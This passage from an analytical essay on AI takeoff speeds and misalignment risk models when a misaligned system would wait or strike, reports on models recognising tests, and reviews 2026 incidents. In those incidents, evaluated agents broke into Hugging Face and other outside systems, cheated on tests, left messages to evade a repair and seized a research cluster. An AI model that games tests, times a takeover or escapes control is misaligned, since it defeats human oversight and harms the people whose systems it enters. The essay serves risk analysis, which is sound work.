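Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought estimates, revised his views in November in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He says each improvement in AI now seems to produce much more research labour than he had thought, but he is only slightly more confident that extra labour can speed up progress without extra chips. METR's findings are evidence against the idea that extra labour is already nearly useless on its own, but computing power might still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months,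 though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but says "It could still go either way."

### Forecasts after the METR report

The AI Futures Project reacted more strongly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed.

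In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts the speed-up five months ahead of "AI 2027". Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4 per cent.

They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They used several methods to estimate when it would arrive.

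| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up from each gain in test scores | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

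The methods rely heavily on data from the same company, so the agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard than AGI. All these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not how quickly companies or governments will put it to use.

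If an AI can take over AI research before it can do nearly everything else, the feedback loop of AI improving AI will be well under way when the first AGI arrives. The time available after AGI could then be much shorter than the pace of earlier years would suggest.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses test scores from many models to compare how well steady and accelerating curves predict data not used to fit them. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, but the cause seems to be reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress for a while without starting a feedback loop. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since set a record on Epoch's index, scoring above the earlier trend for reasoning models. That suggests the fast progress has continued, but test scores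 alone cannot show how much of it AI caused.

### The case against an imminent explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doubts that this feedback loop can sustain itself. In September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to keep going, which puts it between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the minimum needed. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

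The METR report came out six weeks later, but Naam did not change his mind. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares benchmark results with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. One common measure of ability is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. An extrapolation from benchmarks put this length at 26.7 hours for an 80 per cent success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for real research tasks, which would be about 12 minutes.

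OpenAI's results look better at a lower standard of reliability. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents complete without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). An assistant that succeeds about half the time can save a researcher many hours if the researcher can quickly tell which results are right, but it is a long way from replacing the researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities, and gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

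Naam's evidence also comes from inside laboratories, so he disputes how fast AI is improving, not how slowly the economy adopts it. His comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as ordinary research. It is weaker evidence against METR's central finding, because Naam has little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of other laboratories. AI that often fails at long tasks could also still double the pace of research if it meant the shorter ones took researchers almost no time.

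In March, Lambert also thought that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a fast takeoff, although he expected at least a year of rapid progress. Evidence since then makes it hard to maintain that AI contributes little to AI research, but does not yet show that progress would keep accelerating once AI did all of that research.

### How much time each pace would leave

In the opening example, three years of ordinary progress separated the first clear warning from a system nobody could stop. The real gap is unknown and might be much smaller, but the example shows how the gap would change at each pace of progress.

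| Pace after the warning | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| The usual rate | 3 years |
| Twice the usual rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic | 18 months |
| Three years of progress in one | 1 year |
| Ten years of progress in one | Under 4 months |

A developer can shut down its own model in a day, but laws take much longer. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to coming into force. If AI kept improving at its usual rate, a new law might take effect just in time. At twice that rate, governments would mostly have to use powers they already had, and at ten times, they would have little chance to do anything they had not already prepared. Safety researchers would also be short of time, unless AI sped up their work as much as it sped up everything else.

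People also have to learn of the warning. In a slow takeoff of the kind Christiano describes, they could hardly miss the change, because the economy would be growing several times faster than normal. A fast takeoff inside a few companies might be almost invisible from outside. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned this nearly four months after 15 July, a delay that would cover almost eight months of progress if AI were improving at twice the usual pace.

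## Whether a misaligned system would act at once or wait

Faster progress would leave people less time to respond to a warning, but a misaligned system might not give one. If it behaved well until it could win, people would believe nothing was wrong while they still had time to respond.

### The treacherous turn

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes systems that appear aligned during training but reveal different priorities once they are in use and capable enough. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*. An aligned system behaves well because it wants what people want, but a weak misaligned system also behaves well, so that people will release it, trust it and leave it alone. Good behaviour by a weak system therefore reveals little about whether it is aligned, as Yudkowsky also argues.

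Bostrom also imagined the years before the turn. After a driverless lorry crashes or a military drone kills civilians, investigators find that a smarter system would have avoided the mistake. Developers build smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude from long experience that smarter AI is safer. This holds until a system is smart enough to profit from betraying the people who rely on it.

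This means that harm need not come soon after deployment. A system that goes into use in 2028 might do nothing wrong until 2035 because its chances of success were poor until then. Those chances might improve through an event its developer had no part in, such as a government's decision to let AI run the power grid. But a system that was already strong enough at launch could turn on people the same day.

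### A simple model

Suppose that a misaligned system has a chance *p* of taking over if it tries now and a better chance *q* if it tries later. People might retrain it, replace it or switch it off in the meantime, so let *s* be the chance that it survives unaltered until then. If failure costs it everything and it values nothing but a takeover, acting now is worth *p* to it and waiting is worth *s* × *q*. It waits when

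*s* × *q* > *p*.

The table takes *p* as 0.1 and *q* as 0.6.

| Chance of surviving unaltered (*s*) | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Act now |

The system has the same aims and abilities in both rows. Its choice changes only because people are more likely to alter the system in the second row. The choice switches at *s* = *p*/*q*, which is one in six here.

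The patient system is more dangerous to people. Its chance of taking over is 30 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the system that acts at once. The hasty system usually fails, and each failure shows people that they have a problem. People have an even chance of replacing the patient system before it acts, but if they do, they may never learn that it was misaligned.

Extending the example over several years gives a rough idea of how long the system might wait. Suppose that its chance of success doubles each year, from 10 per cent to 20, 40 and then 80, and that people have a 30 per cent chance of replacing it each year. Waiting is the better choice for the first three years, because the doubling outweighs the risk of replacement. At 80 per cent, the remaining gain is too small to justify that risk, so the system acts. The hazard from such a system is therefore zero for three years and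 then jumps. But the system has only a 34 per cent chance of lasting that long (0.7³), so about two times in three, people would replace it without ever having seen it misbehave.

### Rewards for cooperating and modest aims

The model assumes that cooperation is worth nothing to the system, which may be wrong, since a system could get some of what it wants by working with people. If cooperation reliably gave it 30 per cent of what a takeover would, it would not attempt a takeover now, with a 10 per cent chance of success, but it would still attempt one later, with a 60 per cent chance. If cooperation gave it 70 per cent, it would never try. So a reward large enough to deter a weak system may be too small to deter a strong one.

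A reward also has to arrive while the system still exists, or people have to honour it afterwards. If the 70 per cent came only later, a system with a one-in-ten chance of surviving until then would value it at 0.07, less than the 0.10 it could expect from acting at once.

Some systems might be satisfied by modest gains. One that wanted the use of a single data centre would have little reason to conquer the world, and people could give it what it wanted at little expense. It might also be able to steal that much straight away. Suppose theft had a 50 per cent chance of working now and a 60 per cent chance later, but the system had only an even chance of surviving until then. Waiting would reduce its overall chance of success to 30 per cent, so it would steal now. Modest aims therefore make a catastrophe less likely but could make small offences happen sooner.

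The case for waiting also assumes that a system loses everything if its attempt fails. If developers instead treat a failed attempt as a glitch, patch it and keep the system running, the system loses little by trying early and often. People would then get many warnings, provided they recognised them as warnings.

### What would shorten or lengthen the wait

Retraining and replacement by newer models both lower *s*, and today's developers replace models quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and announced the next version about ten weeks later, on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A model that expected to be replaced that soon would have little to gain from a plan that took a decade.

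But only the aim has to survive, not the model. In "AI 2027", Agent-4 accepts being replaced by Agent-5 because it has arranged for Agent-5 to be loyal to it. An aim could outlast many replacements if one generation of models trains the next, or if developers keep using a training method that produces the same flaw. Developers also could not retrain a copy that had escaped.

Yudkowsky argues that rival AIs give a misaligned system another reason to act quickly, since one of them might take over first or help people defend themselves. But if the rivals were willing to join in a takeover, the system would have a reason to wait, because by coordinating they could gain an advantage that none of them had alone.

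Wider use and growing dependence raise *q*. A model's opportunities can grow after training even if its weights do not change. Customers give it access to more accounts and machines, developers run more copies of it, and organisations lose the staff who could do the work without it. Christiano's account of a late revolt depends on these changes.

If a year passes without visible problems, people have less reason to retrain the system, which raises *s*, and more reason to give it authority, which raises *q*. A good record could therefore make further waiting more attractive to a misaligned system, until its odds stop improving.

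### Why a shift in power can bring conflict forward

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) uses a theory of war from political science and pictures a misaligned system as less inclined to wait. In the bargaining model, two sides dispute a pot of resources, and a war would destroy part of it. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each can expect 40 per cent of the original pot from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gave each of them more than that. Two of the usual explanations for why wars still happen are that the sides disagree about who would win and that they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

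Goldstein thinks both problems would be unusually bad between people and AI. There is no record of earlier wars between them, and benchmark scores do not translate into chances of victory. Many people might also refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent. The AI could misjudge its chances as well. In the act-or-wait model, *p* and *q* are the system's own estimates, so an overconfident system might attack years too early and lose.

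Trust is hard because AI would keep getting stronger. In an invented example with the same odds as before, an AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 60 per cent chance next year. A war destroys a tenth of the pot, there is a new pot each year, and whoever wins this year keeps the gains next year too.

- If people attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the pot in each year, or 1.62 in all.
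- If they keep the peace, the AI will be able to expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 from a war next year. It will then accept no deal that leaves people more than 0.46.
- Even if the AI let people have everything this year, they would end up with only 1.46.

People therefore do better by attacking, unless they can hold the AI to its promises next year. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a case of a state acting before its rival grew stronger.

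Whether a peaceful deal is possible depends on the size of the shift. If the AI's chance rose only to 20 per cent, people could hope for as much as 0.82 next year, and a deal would be possible. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden jumps in ability, including any that come from AI improving itself. He also points out that some deals would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI, and letting an AI improve itself would strengthen it, so neither dispute has an obvious halfway point.

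In the simple model, fear of a preventive attack lowers *s*. People who expect the system to have a 60 per cent chance later have good reason to shut it down today, and a system that expects them to do so has less reason to wait. Bostrom argues from much the same motives that the system would wait. The conclusions differ mainly because bargaining theory describes two sides that know they are in conflict, whereas a system that hides its aims gives nobody a reason to attack it. So a misaligned system might wait to act until it expected people to discover its aims.

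Goldstein limits his analysis to AI roughly as powerful as humans, because a far stronger AI would not need to bargain and a far weaker one could not fight. He also notes that a rising power has less reason to upset an arrangement that already suits it, for example because trade is going well, which is the same consideration as the reward for cooperating.

### Whether models recognise tests

To behave well only in tests, a system must be able to tell them from real use. If models could not do this, good behaviour in tests would be fairly strong evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

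The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that examines leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

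Testers also learn less than they used to from models' written reasoning. Without showing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, improving them if the description was right and worsening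 them if it was wrong. A misaligned system that was waiting to act would behave better in tests than in real work, so this result counts against the idea that these six models were faking good behavior in the tests.

A small experiment on a newer model points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they tended to cheat, then added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time without the line and 7 per cent with it. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

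The two findings may be compatible. The added line mentioned behaviour, so it gave Fable 5.2 a hint about the test's purpose as well as its existence, and purpose mattered in OpenAI's experiment. Fable 5.2 may also have read the line as a request to behave well, in which case it was being obedient rather than treacherous. Either way, how a model behaves in a test it understands may not predict how it behaves when it believes nobody is checking its work.

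### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards for approved users in biology and cybersecurity. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1, because recent incidents had made the company less certain. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees, though he says such judgements come down to "vibes".

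On an outside benchmark that gives models opportunities to cheat, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. However, Fable 5.2 seemed to lie and overclaim about as often.

According to XenoSpectrum, in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of better training or because they were better at recognizing tests. AISI had earlier found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research unprompted, but it could not rule out that the models knew they were in a test.

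Anthropic looks for awareness of being tested inside its models as well as in what they write. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal activity review transcripts of its behaviour, and a judge scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 on 43 per cent of transcripts, while three earlier models scored that high on 32 to 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says almost nothing about how much this awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour. Readers would need that figure to judge the rest of the results.

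Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on more than behaviour in tests. It also argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that its training is somewhat unlikely to have produced severe hidden misalignment. In the simple model, weak covert abilities mean that *p* is small, which is reassuring about the present whatever the AI's motives. They are much less reassuring about *q*. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

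### The objection that models lack lasting aims

The reasoning about waiting assumes a system that cares what happens later, and current models may not. They mostly work on separate tasks and may have no stable long-term aim that a takeover would serve. In the simple model, such a system would give the later payoff no weight. It would break rules whenever this helped with its current task, regardless of its long-term chances, so its failures would be early, clumsy and visible.

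Much of what researchers have seen fits this description. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions "in service of a user's goals", while its internal activity indicated that it was aware of crossing a line. After Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI security test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A system waiting for a better opportunity would not take such a risk for so little gain.

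The objection is convincing for most current models but may not hold for AGI. Developers want agents that can run a project for months, and training on long projects rewards persistence. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking applies only to systems that plan and understand what power would do for them, and an AGI in charge of a company's research would probably need to do both. A system can also keep an aim without lasting memory. If the aim is in the weights, every copy starts with it, and thousands of copies could each conclude, without communicating, that it is better to wait before rebelling.

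### What observations would count

A misaligned system that was waiting would have a clean record, just as an aligned one would. Comparing a model's behavior across situations that differ in how likely it is to get caught or how much it could gain would therefore provide more useful evidence.

The case that a misaligned system would wait would be stronger if misbehaviour grew rarer in tests but not in real use, or if a model broke rules mainly when it had a good chance of success. It would be stronger still if a model seemed to be trying to protect its aims from retraining, or if the same unintended aim appeared in many unrelated tasks or in several generations of models. Either finding would suggest an aim stable enough for a system to wait for a chance to pursue it.

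The case for early and visible failure would be stronger if models kept trying things that had no chance of working, and if they misbehaved about as often in tests as in real use. It would also be stronger if the damage grew gradually as models improved, with many medium-sized failures before any very large one, and if the failures mostly served whatever task the user had set and had no common purpose.

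The evidence so far favours clumsiness, but most of it comes from models that were worse at recognising tests than the newest ones. Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the added line, as we would expect if training had succeeded. It cheated much less again with the line, as we would expect from a more calculating model. Repeating Hsu and Arnesen's comparison on each new generation would help to distinguish these explanations. If models that now behave worse in tests than in real work began to behave better in tests, while their conduct in real work stayed the same, their good test results would be much weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

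## What AI incidents so far show about timing and reversal

Incidents with existing AI systems give some direct evidence of how soon harm follows first use and how hard it is to undo. None of these systems was an AGI, but they caused real harm, most of which can be dated. The first three cases below involve systems the public was using. In the other three, a model got into outsiders' computers while its developer was testing it.

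| Case | First use | Harm | Detection | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot gives hostile replies | 7 February 2023 | Within a week | By 15 February | 17 February: Microsoft limits the length of chats |
| An update makes ChatGPT flatter its users | 25 April 2025 | From 25 April | 25–28 April | 28–29 April: OpenAI restores the old version |
| Grok, the chatbot on X, praises Hitler | 7 July 2025 (faulty update) | 8 July | 8 July | 8 July: xAI turns the bot off |
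| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Training in May or June 2026 | 10–13 July | Hugging Face: week of 13 July. OpenAI: 19 July | Hugging Face: by 16 July. OpenAI: from 19 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes malicious software | Testing, before a public version in June 2026 | Between April and July | 24 July | The software library removes it after about an hour. Anthropic stops its cyber tests on 23 July |
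| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Testing, by January 2026 | January | August | Anthropic has told those affected by 9 September |

### Faults that users could see

Bing's chatbot went wrong several times in its first week, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. Microsoft's post on that week, *The new Bing & Edge*, attributes the trouble to chats of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model or draw it into a tone its designers had not intended. Microsoft thought most people would never run into the problem, and admitted it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for entertainment. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had updated the service several times by 17 February. Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per chat and 50 a day, as gHacks' *More Chatting, More Learning*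 describes. The limits prevented the long chats in which the fault appeared but did not change the model.

OpenAI could completely remove the fault in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it still had the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI began to restore the old version after three days and that all free users had it back a day later. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, some expert testers had started to detect the fault before the release, when they noticed that the model "felt slightly off". OpenAI gave more weight to its other tests, which had gone well.

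On 12 July 2025, xAI publicly apologized for its chatbot Grok and explained that a faulty update had made it echo extremist posts by users of X. The update ran for about 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off. xAI blamed the software around the language model and not the model itself, which would have been harder to repair.

In all three cases, people could see the fault on their own screens and complain in public. The company also controlled every copy of the system.

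### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had turned off some of the safeguards it applies for customers, but it meant to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own programs on dozens of the company's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

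The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scoring required more, so they continued for days and gained nothing. Some drifted from their own tasks and began to collect credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. This is a small example of MIRI's claim that most goals give a system a reason to gain power, even though these agents were only trying to pass a test.

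OpenAI had more than six weeks to prevent the break-in. An agent first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May, 45 days before the agents found credentials for Hugging Face. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity at the time. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server by overloading it. Staff opened a security investigation the next day, but the people in charge did not realise that agents had been leaving each other messages on the server. OpenAI closed one route the agents had used, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were online again and had a new place to leave messages.

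That first repair failed because OpenAI had treated the problem as an ordinary security fault, so the agents still had the same impossible tasks and the same habit of looking for a way around them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. People who expect mistakes to surface early were right about this case, but noticing the mistakes was not enough to get them fixed.

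Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses AI to sort security alerts flagged the attack. The company shut the agents out, informed the police and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and its staff linked the alarm to the attack the next day. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials the agents had used by the time OpenAI asked it to.

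Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers consider the incident the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the Python library

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three incidents it found. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python users install packages. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network.

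The library's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, before anyone knew an AI had written it. Anthropic found out on 24 July. It reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed anything. By then a version of Mythos had been publicly available for more than six weeks, going by the date of the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

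Lists of incidents can hide such delays. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists this case under 30 July, the day Anthropic announced it, although the attack happened earlier. Anyone who used those dates to study timing would conclude that the harm and its discovery happened at the same time.

Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In July the company thought the model had probably believed this, and saw the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. The model had seen plenty of evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran parts of the test and made this clearer, it still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the attack to biased reasoning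 and recklessness, and says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

Stopping the tests took a day, but understanding the fault took several more weeks, and Anthropic has not fully fixed it. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so they may act this way less often in the real world.

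### Harm before release

Half of the cases in the table happened while the developer was still testing the model. The Hugging Face case, in which agents broke out of a closed test, is what Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment". The term fits Anthropic's cases less well, because its models did not have to break out of anything. But they too had access to real companies that nobody had decided to give them.

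Apollo Research and METR had both warned in 2025 that AI models could cause harm before launch. Much of the work on internal deployment concerns models that help with a company's own research, but the harm at OpenAI and Anthropic came even earlier, from models that were still being tested.

The testing itself created some of the danger. To find out what a model can do, testers turn off the safeguards that would make it refuse, then ask it to attack something. Anthropic later found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked the company's three original incidents. These models were therefore probably more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been with ordinary customers, at least in this respect. Requiring careful testing before release does not help if the harm occurs during the tests. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*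 (Gangwar, 2026) describes a 14-day waiting period before a developer uses a new model for research. Such a wait would not have prevented these cases either.

Developers could test models more safely in complete isolation, but those tests may be less informative. Anthropic notes that internet access makes tests more realistic, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use.

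A released model can also cause trouble while a company is using it internally. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the message as spam and nobody passed it to the police, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists other cases, some involving government websites, and calls their effects minimal.

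This affects where the hazard curve should begin. A researcher who starts counting at public launch will leave out harm during testing or treat it as a separate problem, instead of counting it as early harm. For a future AGI, risk could begin during training, when only a few employees know the system exists.

### What a developer can take back

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone at once. OpenAI did this with the ChatGPT update. It was able to restrict the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack even further, because no customers relied on it. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access.

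A model is much harder to withdraw once its weights are public. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and, as Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), made the weights public on 4 November. In the twelve days between, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model completely. Now even a government that wanted to remove the model would have to find each downloaded copy.

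Moonshot could publish a corrected version if it discovered a fault. Most people would probably switch if the fault was a nuisance. But if the fault was that the model would help with something dangerous, the people who wanted that help would be the most likely to keep the old version.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so any precautions have to be in place before then. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. That reduced the danger somewhat, but 81 per cent is still a high score.

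Weights that nobody can withdraw can also help defenders, as they helped Hugging Face during the attack. It wanted to use AI to analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions by the agents. It first tried hosted models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A rule against publishing weights would make models easier to withdraw but would also leave defenders more dependent on what a few companies allow.

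Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, because anyone who had copied the credentials could have used them. OpenAI's agents also put some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset, and deleting it there would not delete other people's copies. In another of the incidents Anthropic found, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded users' data from a real company and deleted records, which shutting down the model would not restore.

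A model could also tamper with the training of its successor, as Agent-4 does in "AI 2027". The developer would then have to find every later model that the tampering had affected. This would make a hosted model much harder to withdraw in practice, even though the developer still had every copy. The companies reported no such tampering in any of the six cases.

### How reassuring the quick corrections are

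The record supports the expectation that mistakes will surface and developers will fix them. The three public faults appeared within days of first use, and the companies acted within ten days. The 2026 cases were more serious, but the damage was still limited. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found incidents that most of the victims had missed. Ortutay also reports that in September OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

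The corrections were quickest when many people could see what was wrong. The public doesn't see what a model does during testing, so correction depends on the developer and the victim noticing the problem. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January attack. Its first search missed the attack, which was found only because staff were collecting records for METR.

The public may also learn of an incident long after it happens. Ortutay reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, which Google confirmed in September after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Ortutay also reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics website on 18 June. The prime minister announced this on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The companies may have known much earlier, but other developers cannot check for the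 same problem, and governments cannot respond, until somebody tells them.

These cases show little about correcting a system that would resist correction. Bing had no way to resist a limit on the length of its chats. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to conceal what they did, and in the three July cases none had copied itself elsewhere. The agents at OpenAI did get around a repair, but apparently to pass a test rather than to protect themselves. On 19 July, the day OpenAI's alarm went off, they also gained full control of one of the company's research clusters. A system with longer-term aims might have used that access to hide copies of itself or weaken the monitoring.

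A model that reasons badly can mislead a monitor without meaning to. After the incidents, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

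The table also includes only detected cases, which makes detection look faster than it is, because faults that take longer to find are more likely to be missing. Suppose 100 faults began three years ago, 50 were found within a week, and each of the rest had a 10 per cent chance of being found each year. People would now know of about 64 faults, and 78 per cent of those would have been found within a week, compared with 50 per cent of all the faults.

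Other omissions make the record look worse than it should. Developers may find and fix many faults before they do any harm, and those faults never enter a table of incidents. Anthropic's later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity, which is some evidence that attacks like the known ones are rare, at least at one company. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it was well suited to finding models that had attacked outsiders but not a model that was behaving well until it had a better chance.

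## What the timing means for people alive today

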